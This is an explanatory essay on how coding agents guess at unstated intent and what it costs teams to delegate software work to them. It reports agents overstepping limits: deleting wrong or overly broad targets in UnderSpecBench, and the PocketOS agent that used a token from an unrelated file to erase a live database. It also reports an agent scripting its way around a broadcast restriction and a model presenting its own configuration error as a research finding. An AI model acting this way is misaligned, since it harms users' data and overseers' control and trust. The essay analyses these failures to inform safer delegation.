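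One added sentence told agents to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. With that sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. Following the code was always right in this experiment because the documentation was always the outdated source. In practice, the code may be wrong. If an earlier agent had mistakenly removed cancelled invoices from the tax report, the same sentence could lead the next agent to preserve the mistake. The instruction to report conflicts is therefore more valuable than the instruction to follow the code, as long as somebody reads the reports.

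Outdated commands seem to do less damage, because agents usually work around them within a few steps. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real outdated instructions, using 22 tasks and 732 runs. One was a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs but still nearly always fixed the bug. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra actions per run, a third more than with the correct command. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, which was easy to miss because the command often appeared to have succeeded. No agent corrected the context file in any of the 732 runs, so the problem would have recurred in every later session.

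An outdated reason is harder to detect. A script can check whether a folder exists, but not whether the tax office still requires every invoice number. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of using such documents in one complex codebase, describes a script that warns the agent whenever part of the code has changed but its specification hasn't. It was introduced after outdated documents had led agents to write conflicting code at least twice. The script would catch a document that hadn't been updated to match the code, but not a change in the law.

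Writing rules down can be worthwhile even if some of them go out of date. In the study by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents chose the preferred practice 100% of the time with a good rule, 33% with no rule and 0% with a rule that prescribed the worse practice. At those rates, agents would choose well as often as their rules were correct, so having rules would beat having none if more than about a third were still correct. That threshold would be higher where agents already guess well without a rule, or where following a bad rule does more damage than guessing wrong, as it did when Codex rewrote working code.

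### What people don't write down

Someone has to realise that a rule needs writing down. The two people who knew about the tax office may have thought it too obvious to mention. Teams often discover such a rule only after someone breaks it, as in Díaz and colleagues' example of the engineer who makes the same correction three times. *Codified Context* similarly advises developers to write something down once they have explained it twice. This stops a mistake from recurring but doesn't prevent the first one, which could be the faulty tax report.

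Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into rules. Naur's compiler came with long written discussions of its design, but the second group of programmers still proposed changes that would have ruined it. Developers can write in a context file that the tax report needs every invoice, but they can't list every future change that might violate that requirement.

People will also read only so much. One practitioner in Claudino and colleagues' study doubted that anyone would review all the documents agents produce. Length may matter less to agents. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a context file and an agent's success or costs, although the longest file written by developers had only about 2,000 words.

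### Reasons written by a model

If a team asks a model to explain years of undocumented code, the model can save later agents some searching by collecting what the repository already contains. But it can only guess at reasons nobody recorded. A stronger model may describe the code more accurately, but it has no better access to those reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues found that files generated by stronger models weren't consistently better. Success rose by 2% on average on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CTXBench.

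A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Suppose a model documents the invoice program and writes that the tax report includes cancelled invoices "so that the accountant can check refunds". This reason is plausible and fits the code, but it is wrong. A year later, the company moves refunds to another system and asks an agent to remove code that is no longer needed. The agent reads the explanation, concludes that the report no longer has to include cancelled invoices, and breaks the report by removing them. Without the explanation, it might have left the report alone or asked.

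By then, nobody may remember that the explanation was a guess. If it is in the context file, the harness presents it to every new session as an instruction. Agents already edit these files. In a separate set of 33,097 pull requests by agents, Gao and Chen found 692 that changed an AGENTS.md file. Díaz and colleagues suggest that agents can propose rules but the team should approve them. To approve a reason rather than a rule, the reviewer would have to know or find out whether it is true, because an explanation can fit the code perfectly and still be wrong.

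A model can also leave the unknown parts blank. Claudino and colleagues turned EPIC into instructions for agents and tried them on a project's existing guidance. The guidance relied on a file that only a setup step creates, but didn't mention the step. The agent found the step in the repository and added it. The guidance also left some policies undecided, which the repository couldn't resolve, so the agent rightly wrote questions for the developers. This was a single demonstration, and Claudino and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent can tell which gaps need a person's answer.

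## What wrong guesses do to live systems and to the codebase

When an agent guesses at something only a person could have told it, the damage from a wrong guess depends mostly on when someone notices it and whether they can still undo it.

Suppose a developer tells the invoice agent to "remove the cancelled invoices". If the agent hides them everywhere and a test of the tax report fails, it can fix its change within minutes. If no such test exists, the change goes live, and by the time the accountant notices, the company may have to correct a tax return as well as the code. The agent could also take "remove" literally and delete the records from the company's database, in which case the company could recover them only from backups. Tests offer little protection against this because the deletion takes effect as soon as the agent runs the command.

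### Vague requests on live systems

Agents increasingly do operations work, such as restarting services, deleting old files and changing how traffic reaches a website. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle vague requests for this kind of work. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

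The researchers wrote 32 versions of the request in each family, for a total of 2,208. They varied how clearly the request stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether the work was on a contained system or on a shared or live one (two levels). The vaguest targets were phrases that could refer to several objects, such as "the old one". The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same within each family. The agents worked in isolated test environments with confirmation switched off, so no person approved their commands.

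After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state. Suppose a user wants to delete `late-fee-test`, a branch (a separate line of development). If the agent deletes only that branch, the run is a Safe Success. If it deletes the user's other branch, `late-fee-rates`, the run is a Wrong Target. OverScope means the action went further than the task required. For example, a command that deletes every branch whose name starts with `late-fee` would be OverScope, and also a Wrong Target because it deletes `late-fee-rates`. Ji and colleagues count a run as overstepping if either label applies.

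| Harness and model | Safe Success, all runs | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

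The paper's detailed results show that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract gives the higher range as the share of all runs. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, while the others acted in about half. It therefore had the most boundary crossings as well as the most Safe Successes, and a benchmark that counted only successes would have ranked it first.

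Unclear targets did the most harm. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were Safe Successes. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% were Safe Successes, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong target. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the share of Safe Successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

When several objects fit a request equally well, an agent that guesses will inevitably cause some of this harm, so it has good reason to ask which one the user means. But DeepSeek-v4 acted almost as often with the vaguest targets (81.3% of runs) as with exact ones (82.9%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was more careful in Claude Code, acting in 65.3% of runs with exact targets and 36.4% with the vaguest.

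Agents acted almost as often on systems described as shared or live (64.0% of runs) as on those described as contained (65.5%), and they were no more accurate on the live ones. This is worrying, because an agent that weighed the possible loss would act less readily on a live system. However, only the wording of the request differed. An agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same environment in both cases, and may have given the wording less weight for that reason.

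The kind of system mattered more. OverScope rates ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven categories where a task changes one limited object, such as a branch or a file. They were 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. The 77.2% figure is rough because the paper gives the number of task families in that category as seven in one place and three in another.

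These rates don't predict how often agents cause damage at work. The models were small or are now old, and a person approving each command would have stopped some of the mistakes. But approval may catch fewer mistakes than one would hope. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers test changes before customers see them.

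The agent ran into credentials that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume with a single command that took nine seconds, erasing the live database and its backups.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery came after an outage of more than 30 hours.

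Ji and colleagues say the user meant the staging environment, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. Crane's post doesn't include the original request, so it is hard to judge how clear the limit was. A clearer one might not have helped. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent said it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. An agent that believed this would have thought it was complying even with an explicit order to stay away from live data. But the agent wrote this explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the deletion.

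If the explanation is accurate, the agent lacked a fact about how Railway's volumes work. It could have looked for that fact in Railway's documentation, which it admitted it had not read. One of its rules also prohibited guessing, and another prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks a project's changes, unless the user asked for them. The second rule doesn't mention databases, but its purpose plainly covers them.

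The wrong guess was disastrous because of the token's permissions. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He blames Railway for giving no warning. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could have chosen a narrower token, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. With a token that worked only in staging, the agent could have made the same guess and received an error message.

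Railway's dashboard also let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface for programs, did not. Another customer had run into this problem less than two weeks before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee explains that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent. After the incident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour period to the API.

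PocketOS also had no recent backup that it could restore by itself. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters. The agent's guess started the incident, but a narrower token would probably have prevented the loss, and a way to undo the deletion or an independent backup would have made it much shorter.

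### How a guess becomes precedent

A wrong code change is usually easier to reverse than a deleted database, if somebody recognises that it is wrong. Recognising the mistake becomes harder once the team has merged the change, because a guess in the codebase looks like any other decision.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly existing code influences agents. They built a small web application and asked four agents to extend it. The task left one choice open, such as whether to send an ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted both options. With no examples to follow, the agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs.

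Nearby code had the most influence. The new function belonged with three existing files. When one of these used the less common option, 21% of the agents' solutions did too. The share rose to 49% with two files and 96% with all three. Three files in a neighbouring part of the application had almost no effect (4%) if the nearest files used a different option.

Following existing code is usually sensible, and in these experiments the prompt told the agents to follow its conventions. But Zhu and colleagues also tested agents on four real open-source projects without giving them guidance about the choice. The agents followed the nearest code in all 945 working solutions whose error handling the researchers could classify. When choosing a reply format, they followed it 85% of the time. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines the same kind of copying for security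 flaws, using versions of a repository that differ only in how secure the related code is.

Suppose the invoice company's agent has to guess whether to calculate the 2% late fee on the total before or after tax. It chooses the total before tax, but the company's contracts require the total after tax. On an invoice for €1,000 plus 20% tax, the customer pays a fee of €20 instead of €24. No test covers the difference, so the team merges the change.

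In March, another agent adds reminder emails that state the amount owed. It finds the calculation and copies it, so the emails match the invoices. In May, a developer asks for more tests, and an agent runs the code, sees a fee of €20 and writes a test that expects €20. In July, an agent updates AGENTS.md and writes that late fees apply to the amount before tax.

By autumn, the invoice code, the emails, a test and a document all match the same wrong fee calculation. A new developer who suspects a mistake might reasonably conclude that the company wanted the fee this way. If an agent corrects the calculation, the test fails, and the agent may well undo its correction.

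The four pieces of evidence together are no stronger than the first guess alone. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each source is right 80% of the time. If four independent sources agreed, the odds that they were right would be (0.8 ÷ 0.2)⁴, or 256 to 1. Here three of the sources copied the first, so the odds are only 4 to 1.

A written rule can stop the copying. When all the existing code favoured one option, Zhu and colleagues gave agents a rule that required the other and stated that it took precedence. The agents produced working code that obeyed the rule in 59 of 60 runs, versus 38 of 60 with only an example of the other option. In the real projects, a rule in the context file raised the figure from 0 to 117 of 120 runs. In the invoice company's case, someone would first have to notice the €4. One sentence from the accountant could then correct future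 changes, but the company would still have to find the existing copies.

### Mistakes carried through three changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how mistakes build up. The researchers took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Across five agent systems and two models, this produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

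Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier work than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. It grew to 14.0 points when the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass, with a success rate of 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

In one sequence of tasks, an agent working on unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, had to add a function that accepted text directly. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent found its earlier code, reused the faulty method and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

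Such inherited failures explain most of the gap. Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test, and agents got every test to pass in only 1.9% of the tasks they began from those points. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the new task, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code isn't inherently harder to build on.

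That is encouraging, but the tests were hidden, so the agents had no direct warning of the failures they inherited. A team also gets no direct warning when an agent breaks a rule that no test covers. Not every inherited failure came from a wrong guess. In 28% of cases the agent had produced no valid change, and in another 26% the tests failed because of missing names or mismatched interfaces.

A change can also pass its tests and still cause failures later. An agent asked to make the library parse_crontab work with Python 3 corrected only the lines involved in the task. The developers had instead added definitions that covered the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third task, newer code in the project relied on the developers' definitions, and eight of the ten tests failed on the agent's version.

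### Reports of lost understanding

A mistaken late fee is easy to correct if someone at the company remembers that nobody ever decided on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, about losing this kind of understanding. The sources describe developers who couldn't explain code they had merged, even though it passed its tests, and some who avoided parts of a system they no longer trusted. One author wrote that a ten-minute repair can become "a four-hour forensic investigation" when no one understands the system.

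According to several of the accounts, developers used to learn about a program while writing it, and they lose that opportunity when an agent writes the code. Reviewing the code could partly make up for this, but some teams receive more generated code than they can review closely. The reasons for a change may also exist only in the conversation with the agent, which the team doesn't keep. One author describes the result as a codebase that persists without its justification.

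Lost understanding also makes it harder for agents to get help. If an agent asks about the late fee, a developer who never knew the rule may look at the existing code and answer "before tax", which only repeats the earlier agent's guess.

These reports show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find teams without these problems. They deliberately give no frequencies, and warn that people who write about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical. There is some experimental evidence that individuals lose understanding. The review cites a study by Alakmeh and colleagues in which participants who let AI steer their work completed their tasks but were significantly less able to explain them.

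Nobody seems to have measured how wrong guesses or lost understanding accumulate over months or years in a real codebase. Pan and colleagues stop after three changes and call for longer sequences, and Tavantzis and colleagues leave the question to future research. Storey argues that each generation of AI-assisted development compounds intent debt, which is plausible but not a measurement. To test it, researchers could have a team label each guess when an agent makes it and keep the labels hidden from later developers and agents. A year or two later, they could count how many guesses survived, how often they were copied into other code, and how many the team now believed were decisions.

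## Which software work to delegate, and on what terms

Companies have to decide which work to delegate to an agent long before anyone finishes a two-year study of hidden guesses, but they can compare their options with a rough calculation.

### What delegating costs

Let *r* be the hours a person spends instructing the agent and reviewing its work, and *P* the chance that the work is right. Let *H* be the hours a person needs to do or redo the task, *d* the chance that review catches an error, and *M* the cost, in hours, of an error that review misses. If the reviewer catches an error, a person redoes the task. If not, the company pays *M* later. On average, delegating costs

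*r* + (1 − *P*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*M*]

Delegating makes sense when this sum is less than *H*, the cost of doing the task by hand. This is the same kind of comparison as in the asking rule, applied to a whole task.

With the invented values *r* = 0.5, *P* = 0.41, *H* = 4, *d* = 0.7 and *M* = 20, a wrong result adds an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 hours. Delegating therefore takes an average of 0.5 + 0.59 × 8.8, or about 5.7 hours, while a person could do the task in four. The table shows how much each value would have to change, with the others fixed, before delegating took less time.

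| Number | In the example | Delegating becomes cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the work is right (*P*) | 41% | above 60% |
| Chance review catches an error (*d*) | 70% | above 88% |
| Cost of a missed error (*M*) | 20 hours | below 10.4 hours |
| Time to do the task by hand (*H*) | 4 hours | above 6.9 hours |
| Instruction and review (*r*) | 0.5 hours | never (5.2 hours even at zero) |

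Cutting the time spent on instructions and review is therefore the only saving that can't help here, though it is the most tempting. If the developer instead spends another half hour stating the intent, and this raises *P* to 0.9, delegating takes 1 + 0.1 × 8.8, or about 1.9 hours on average. Even if review caught no mistakes, delegating would still take less time than doing the task by hand.

The extra half hour saves at least as much time as it takes if it raises *P* by about six percentage points (0.5 ÷ 8.8). For delegating to be faster than doing the task by hand, the half hour has to bring *P* up to 66%. With complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 75% of the freelance tasks in SWE-CLAR, and at that rate delegating would take 3.2 hours. But stating the intent doesn't help much when the agent can't do the work. Agents that took over half-finished projects in *Take It From Here* succeeded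 only 8.1% of the time even with correct requirements, and at that rate delegating would take 9.1 hours.

*d* needs particular care because reviewers may catch 70% of ordinary bugs and still miss nearly every breach of a rule they have never heard of. If *d* is zero, delegating in the original example takes 12.3 hours. For the change to `list_invoices`, five minutes with the accountant would have been more useful than an hour of another developer's time.

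The formula also assumes that people always get the task right. The developer at the invoice company didn't know the tax rule either and might have written the same filter. Suppose work done by hand has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed error that adds 20 hours of work. Doing the task by hand then takes six hours on average, and delegating it takes about 6.5, since the person who redoes rejected work can also make errors. The difference shrinks from 1.7 hours to 0.5.

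### How often maintainers would accept the work

A team that takes *P* from a benchmark's pass rate will probably set it too high. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes by five models from 2024 and 2025, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing changes.

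The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code was poor or ignored the project's standards, broke something else, or didn't solve the problem. Missing intent could explain some rejections of each kind, but METR didn't measure this, and an agent can write clumsy code even with full knowledge of a project. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems, which would mean the agents mostly lacked information that somebody could have given them.

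FrontierCode comes closer to testing intent. Its prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and Lu and colleagues expect the agent to infer the maintainer's intent from the same context a human contributor would have. In one task, the agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, those warnings will be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so a change that fails it scores zero.

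Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds more of what the company calls thoroughness criteria, which cover unstated requirements that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. But in the OpenRefine task, the agent had to leave the sibling format as it was. An agent therefore has to find out whether the project needs a broad fix or a narrow one, rather than always making the same kind.

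Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. This drop can't be attributed to missing intent alone, because the new tasks also need larger changes, with 89% more lines in the reference solutions, and have more criteria of other kinds. Cognition says, based on its experience with Devin, the coding agent it sells, that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, but it publishes no separate score for these skills. The thoroughness criteria cover only recoverable gaps, since it would be unfair to grade a model on a rule that nobody could have inferred.

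FrontierCode also tests agents only on autonomous work in a container, according to Epoch AI, whose review of version 1.1 found too little information for a verdict. Cognition's ideal agent carries out an informal request without repeated corrections or clarifications. That is a reasonable goal when the agent can recover what the request leaves out, but a team can't tell from the scores whether an agent would ask about details it can't recover.

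### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work models could take over. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For the next round, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

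*P* was zero for every task in the second round because, by Epoch AI's standard, an employee who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that *P* is 0.65. But a person can often repair a mostly correct result faster than they could start again. In the invented example, if repairing a caught error takes one hour instead of four, the time for delegating falls from 5.7 hours to 4.5. It is still above four hours because the missed errors alone account for 3.5.

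Missing intent may have contributed to some of the failures. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while the organisation's designer made a simple one. The examples showed what a good chart looked like, so the model could have inferred at least some of the missing intent. Other mistakes had nothing to do with intent. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. Hong and colleagues observe that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, but they didn't give a model the same task with and without the missing information. The tests also cover only one organisation and include much non-software work.

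### Whether AI saves developers time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's first productivity trial, which is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

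Becker and colleagues list unwritten project knowledge among the factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. One developer said the model had no information about an odd case of backward compatibility that required the team to keep a particular line. This explanation comes from developers' reports, since the trial didn't vary how much project information the AI had. The developers' expertise is another likely factor, because people who know a codebase well have a low *H*, which makes any help harder to justify.

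In February 2026, METR published early results from a second trial. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the work on which AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design. The trial also can't show whether agents had become better at handling missing intent or just at programming.

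### What people who build agents do about it

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software agents, then surveyed 80 more. Sixteen of the 20 said agents had made their programming faster, and none reported a slowdown. The first METR trial is a reason not to rely on such impressions, but the interviewees were describing much newer tools than those in the trial.

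They said that the effort had moved to reviewing. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. In the delegation formula, that team had kept *r* down by letting *d* fall, which is a poor choice if missed errors have serious consequences.

Interviewees also described reasons, old constraints and conventions that existed only in developers' heads. "Some knowledge is passed down by word of mouth," one said, adding that he could ask a developer why the code was written a certain way but the model couldn't. Loading more of the repository into the prompt didn't solve this, and some teams found that it buried the important parts.

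Their teams had two main remedies. They wrote down recurring rules and pitfalls as project rules, troubleshooting guides or reusable instructions called skills. They also set agents to pause instead of guessing when they discovered mid-task that they needed information the repository didn't contain. A developer then found whoever knew the answer and turned it into an instruction. The invoice company would have needed this step too. About 84% of survey respondents rated each remedy effective.

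These ratings are opinions from people who build agents and may want their methods to work. Most interviewees worked at large technology companies, where somebody who knows the answer may be easier to find. Lyu and colleagues didn't count how many errors came from missing intent or how many the remedies prevented. The pause also works only if the agent notices that intent is missing.

### Four terms of delegation

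A developer who delegates a task can let the agent work autonomously, have it ask questions first, require it to list its assumptions for review, or make it pause before any irreversible step. Each option suits a different kind of gap in what the agent knows.

| Terms | Gaps they handle | What they leave | A suitable task in the invoice program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous work | Recoverable gaps that the agent finds | Anything only a person knows | Correct a spelling mistake on the account page |
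| Questions first | Unrecoverable gaps that are visible before coding | Gaps that appear later or that nobody suspects | Add a 2% late fee |
| Reviewed list of assumptions | Guesses that the reviewer can recognise as wrong | Guesses that the agent doesn't list | Hide cancelled invoices from customers |
| Pausing at irreversible steps | None, but it limits the damage from a wrong guess | Wrong guesses in ordinary code | Delete old invoice records |

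Letting an agent **work autonomously** is reasonable when the request and repository contain everything the task needs, or when a wrong guess would do little harm. Even a capable agent can miss a rule it had enough information to work out, so the important rules should have tests, especially where one task involves several of them.

**Asking questions first** raises *P* before anyone writes code, and in SWE-CLAR it worked much better than asking during coding. It suits the late fee, where the choice between before and after tax is easy to foresee. The person responding has to know the answer or have the authority to decide it.

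**A reviewed list of assumptions** mostly raises *d*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose reading the list takes six minutes and raises *d* from 70% to 90%. In the invented example, the total time for delegating then falls from 5.7 hours to 3.9, just below the time for doing the task by hand. The list also lets a busy person answer several questions at once, and the agent doesn't have to wait.

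An agent can't list an assumption it doesn't know it is making, but it may help to have the agent list every part of the program that uses a function it changed, along with what it assumed about each part. For `list_invoices`, that list would have included the tax report whether or not the agent suspected a problem. The developer could then have sent that entry to the accountant.

**Pausing at irreversible steps** mainly reduces *M* and supplies no missing information. It matters most in operations work, where the agents in UnderSpecBench were hardly more cautious on live systems. Telling an agent to pause isn't enough, because it also has to recognise the danger, which the PocketOS agent apparently didn't.

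Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues about similar failures of written limits. In one case, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the prompt, through narrow permissions, isolated environments and software that blocks dangerous commands until a person authorises them. About 81% of respondents rated this effective. Requests for authorisation should be rare, since people who approve nearly all of them soon stop reading them.

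A developer can combine these terms. For a change to how a company stores invoices, the agent might ask about the tax rules first, list its assumptions with the finished code, and have no access to the live database. Applying all these terms to a spelling mistake would take more work than correcting it.

### The case for delegating freely

When someone can check the result easily and throw it away, even an unreliable agent is worth using. If review catches every error, *d* is 1 and delegating costs *r* + (1 − *P*)*H*. That is less than *H* whenever

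*P* > *r*/*H*

Suppose a one-off chart would take a person two hours, and asking an agent for it and checking the result takes 12 minutes. Delegating saves time on average if the agent has more than a 10% chance of getting it right. The developer should skip the interview and the list of assumptions, because looking at the chart is quicker. Epoch AI already partly automates a basic charting step, since Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

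A wrong guess can even be useful here, because people often find it easier to object to something they can see than to describe what they want in advance. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that product managers now build a demo before writing any requirements, because a demo takes so little work to build. A team that insisted on complete requirements first would lose this advantage and might write the wrong requirements anyway.

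Teams can also make more of their work easy to undo. Backups, separate test environments and gradual releases all reduce *M*, the time lost to a missed error. In the original example, cutting *M* from 20 hours to five brings the total time for delegating down to three hours, even if the agent doesn't improve and the team writes down no more intent. For a team with decades of undocumented code, this may be quicker than recovering all the reasons behind that code.

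Work that is easy to discard or check at first doesn't always stay that way. Lyu and colleagues warn that agents can turn a half-formed requirement into a large amount of plausible code before the developer has settled what they want. If the demo works, the team may be tempted to keep it, and later agents will copy its guesses. Many small tasks can also overwhelm the people who check them, so *d* falls even though each task looked easy to review. A team that delegates freely should therefore decide in advance which results it will throw away, and review any of them it ends up keeping as if they were new work. For a demo of the late fee, that would mean asking the accountant about the calculation before sending the first real invoice.
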